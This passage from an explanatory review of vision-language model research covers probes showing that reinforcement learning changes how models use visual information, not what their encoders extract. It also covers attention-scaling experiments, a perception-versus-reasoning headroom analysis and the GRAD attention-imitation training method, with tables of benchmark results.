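The encoder's scores stayed flat while the language model's rose. A second model, Qwen3-VL-4B, showed the same pattern in FrozenLake. The researchers conclude that reinforcement learning improved how the models use visual information, not how their encoders extract it.

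The table also shows that a probe can miss information that is present. Even before training, the probe did better on the language model's vectors than on the encoder's. The language model receives the image only through the encoder, so the extra information must have been in the encoder's output in a form that the small probe couldn't extract. The encoder could therefore have changed in ways that these probes didn't detect, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge.

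The results show more clearly that the model left information unused. Before training, it answered only 28.9% of the hole-counting questions correctly, while a probe on its last layer got 80.6% right. The comparison is uneven because the probe had learned from 720 labelled pictures, but that layer's vectors plainly held much more information than the model's answers reflected.

### Attention is not the same as reading

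Zhang and colleagues suspected that too little of the model's attention went to the image. They divided the average attention per image token by the average over all tokens. In the untrained model, this ratio was 0.340 for image tokens, compared with 2.698 for text tokens. Reinforcement learning raised the image ratio only slightly, to 0.358.

To test whether attention matters, the researchers left the model's weights unchanged and added a constant, λ, to the attention score of every image token in the later half of the layers. Attention weights are proportional to the exponential of these scores, so this multiplies each image token's attention weight relative to the text tokens by e^λ, or about 1.65 when λ = 0.5.

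| Attention raised for | FrozenLake | EzPoints | Sokoban | Navigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 28.9% | 82.2% | 25.0% | 78.8% |
| Image tokens | 33.9% | 83.3% | 27.9% | 80.5% |
| Text tokens | 23.3% | 77.8% | 24.3% | 78.8% |

More attention to the image helped in every environment, but only slightly. It added nine correct answers on 180 test pictures in FrozenLake, two on 180 in EzPoints and four on 140 in Sokoban. Tuning the constants on labelled examples had a larger effect, raising Qwen3-VL-4B's accuracy in FrozenLake from 42.2% to 53.3%, slightly above the 51.9% it reached through reinforcement learning. Much of the ability to count holes must therefore have been available before reinforcement learning.

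An attention weight measures how much a vector contributes to the next step, but not whether later layers interpret it correctly. A model could attend mostly to the right point on a chart and still read 0.01 as 0.1. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work in which models identified the relevant visual evidence internally but failed to use it in their answers. Adding a constant also can't direct a model to the right part of the image, because it strengthens every part equally.

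The title of their paper is therefore slightly overstated. The probes found no improvement in "perceiving" if the word means what the encoder extracts. But interpreting image vectors is also part of perception, and the number of holes became easier to decode in the middle of the language model. LookBack, which turned a model's claims into separate questions about the picture, also improved critiques without changing the encoder.

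### Evidence that the encoder can improve

*RL makes MLLMs see better than SFT* (Junha Song and colleagues, 2025) reached a different conclusion, and Li and colleagues cite it as evidence that reinforcement learning can improve the image encoder more than supervised fine-tuning does. According to Zhang and colleagues, the study used direct preference optimization, which produced stronger and more localised visual representations.

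Both results can be true. Zhang and colleagues used a different training method, which rewarded success in a game. Song and colleagues compared their encoder with a fine-tuned one, so theirs could do better without improving much on its original state. The probes for counting holes and boxes also cover only a small part of what an encoder might learn. A direct test would apply the same probes to one encoder before training and after each of the three methods.

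So far, the flat probe scores in a few games show only that one kind of reward can greatly improve a model's play without making certain facts easier to read from the encoder's output. They don't establish that pretraining permanently determines what information the encoder can extract from an image.

### Measuring limits of perception and reasoning

Errors on the same test can have different causes in different models. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured these causes in *Perception or Reasoning?* by giving a model stronger help with one ability at a time, with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6-Luna as the helpers.

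To test perception, a helper describes the picture in detail without seeing the question, and the original model uses the description to answer again. In one example, Qwen3-VL-4B reads the crossing point of two lines on an economic graph as 500. A helper's description gives it as 400, and the model then answers correctly. To test reasoning, the original model describes the picture, and a helper answers from that description. The researchers count this as a repair only if the helper can also answer from the picture itself.

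perceptual headroom = errors fixed by a better description ÷ all errors

reasoning headroom = errors fixed by a better reasoner ÷ all errors

The two can overlap because either kind of help may fix the same error. The researchers measured both for four models on 200 questions from each of 17 benchmarks.

| Test | Qwen3-VL-4B, perceptual | Qwen3-VL-4B, reasoning | Gemma-3-27B, perceptual | Gemma-3-27B, reasoning |
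|---|---|---|---|---|
| PerceptionBench | 42% | 13% | 35% | 16% |
| MathVista | 15% | 6% | 18% | 9% |
| MMMU | 46% | 57% | 47% | 54% |
| MME | 38% | 47% | 79% | 51% |
| Average of 17 tests | 43% | 36% | 48% | 36% |

A test's subject poorly predicts what limits a model. On MathVista, a mathematics test, better descriptions fixed more errors than better reasoning did for all four models. On MME, a broad test of perception and cognition, Qwen3-VL-4B had more room to improve in reasoning, while Gemma had more in perception.

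Comparisons between the two kinds of headroom favour perception, because the model can get up to four new attempts with better descriptions (two descriptions, each with and without the picture) but only two in the reasoning test. The researchers don't report how many errors extra attempts alone would fix. A good description can also contain the answer, as the description of the economic graph did.

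#### Where reinforcement learning helps

Yang and colleagues then report that gains from reinforcement learning shrink as perceptual headroom grows, and increase when reasoning accounts for more of the errors that either kind of help can fix. They show these relationships as fitted lines without correlation coefficients, but their tables let readers check the results for plain GRPO. The gains below are relative to each model's starting score.

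| Test | Qwen3-VL-2B, perceptual headroom | Qwen3-VL-2B, gain | Qwen3-VL-4B, perceptual headroom | Qwen3-VL-4B, gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-Vision | 22% | +34% | 32% | +22% |
| MMMU | 41% | +5% | 46% | +3% |
| PerceptionBench | 43% | −6% | 42% | +4% |
| MMMU-Pro | 46% | +11% | 43% | +6% |
| VisNumBench | 54% | +1% | 54% | +5% |
| MME | 55% | +8% | 38% | 0% |
| ScienceQA | 73% | +2% | 70% | +2% |

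For GRPO, the correlation between perceptual headroom and gain is −0.65 for the smaller model and −0.48 for the larger one, but both correlations are close to zero without one mathematics test, MATH-Vision. The relationship with reasoning is no more reliable, with correlations of 0.42 and 0.01. The researchers' plots also include another training algorithm and may show a clearer pattern.

The same comparison would help interpret Ariadne, where training on mazes could have improved how the model read them, how it planned a path, or both.

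#### Teaching attention directly

An ordinary reward affects attention only indirectly, through the text the model writes, so Yang and colleagues added a direct signal. Their method, GRAD, takes the attempt with the highest reward in each group of eight and trains the below-average attempts to distribute their attention over the image in the same way. If two of the eight read a chart correctly, the other six are trained to match the attention of one of those two. GRAD doesn't need a stronger teacher model, but it still needs an answer key for the rewards.

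| Training | Qwen3-VL-2B, average of seven tests | Qwen3-VL-2B, PerceptionBench | Qwen3-VL-4B, average of seven tests | Qwen3-VL-4B, PerceptionBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.0 | 22.7 | 54.6 | 24.8 |
| GRPO | 46.5 | 21.3 | 57.0 | 25.7 |
| Vision-SR1 | 47.9 | 23.7 | 58.2 | 29.1 |
| GRAD | 49.4 | 24.4 | 59.5 | 27.9 |

GRAD had the best average for both models, though Vision-SR1, which rewards useful descriptions of the picture, did better on PerceptionBench with the larger model. In a variant that didn't restrict imitation to image tokens, copying a random attempt instead of the best one lowered the smaller model's average from 47.9 to 45.5, below plain GRPO.

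These gains suggest that rewards can improve how a model uses an image when the training signal reaches its attention. But like GRPO, GRAD has no training signal when all eight attempts fail, which may happen if the encoder has lost a crucial detail.
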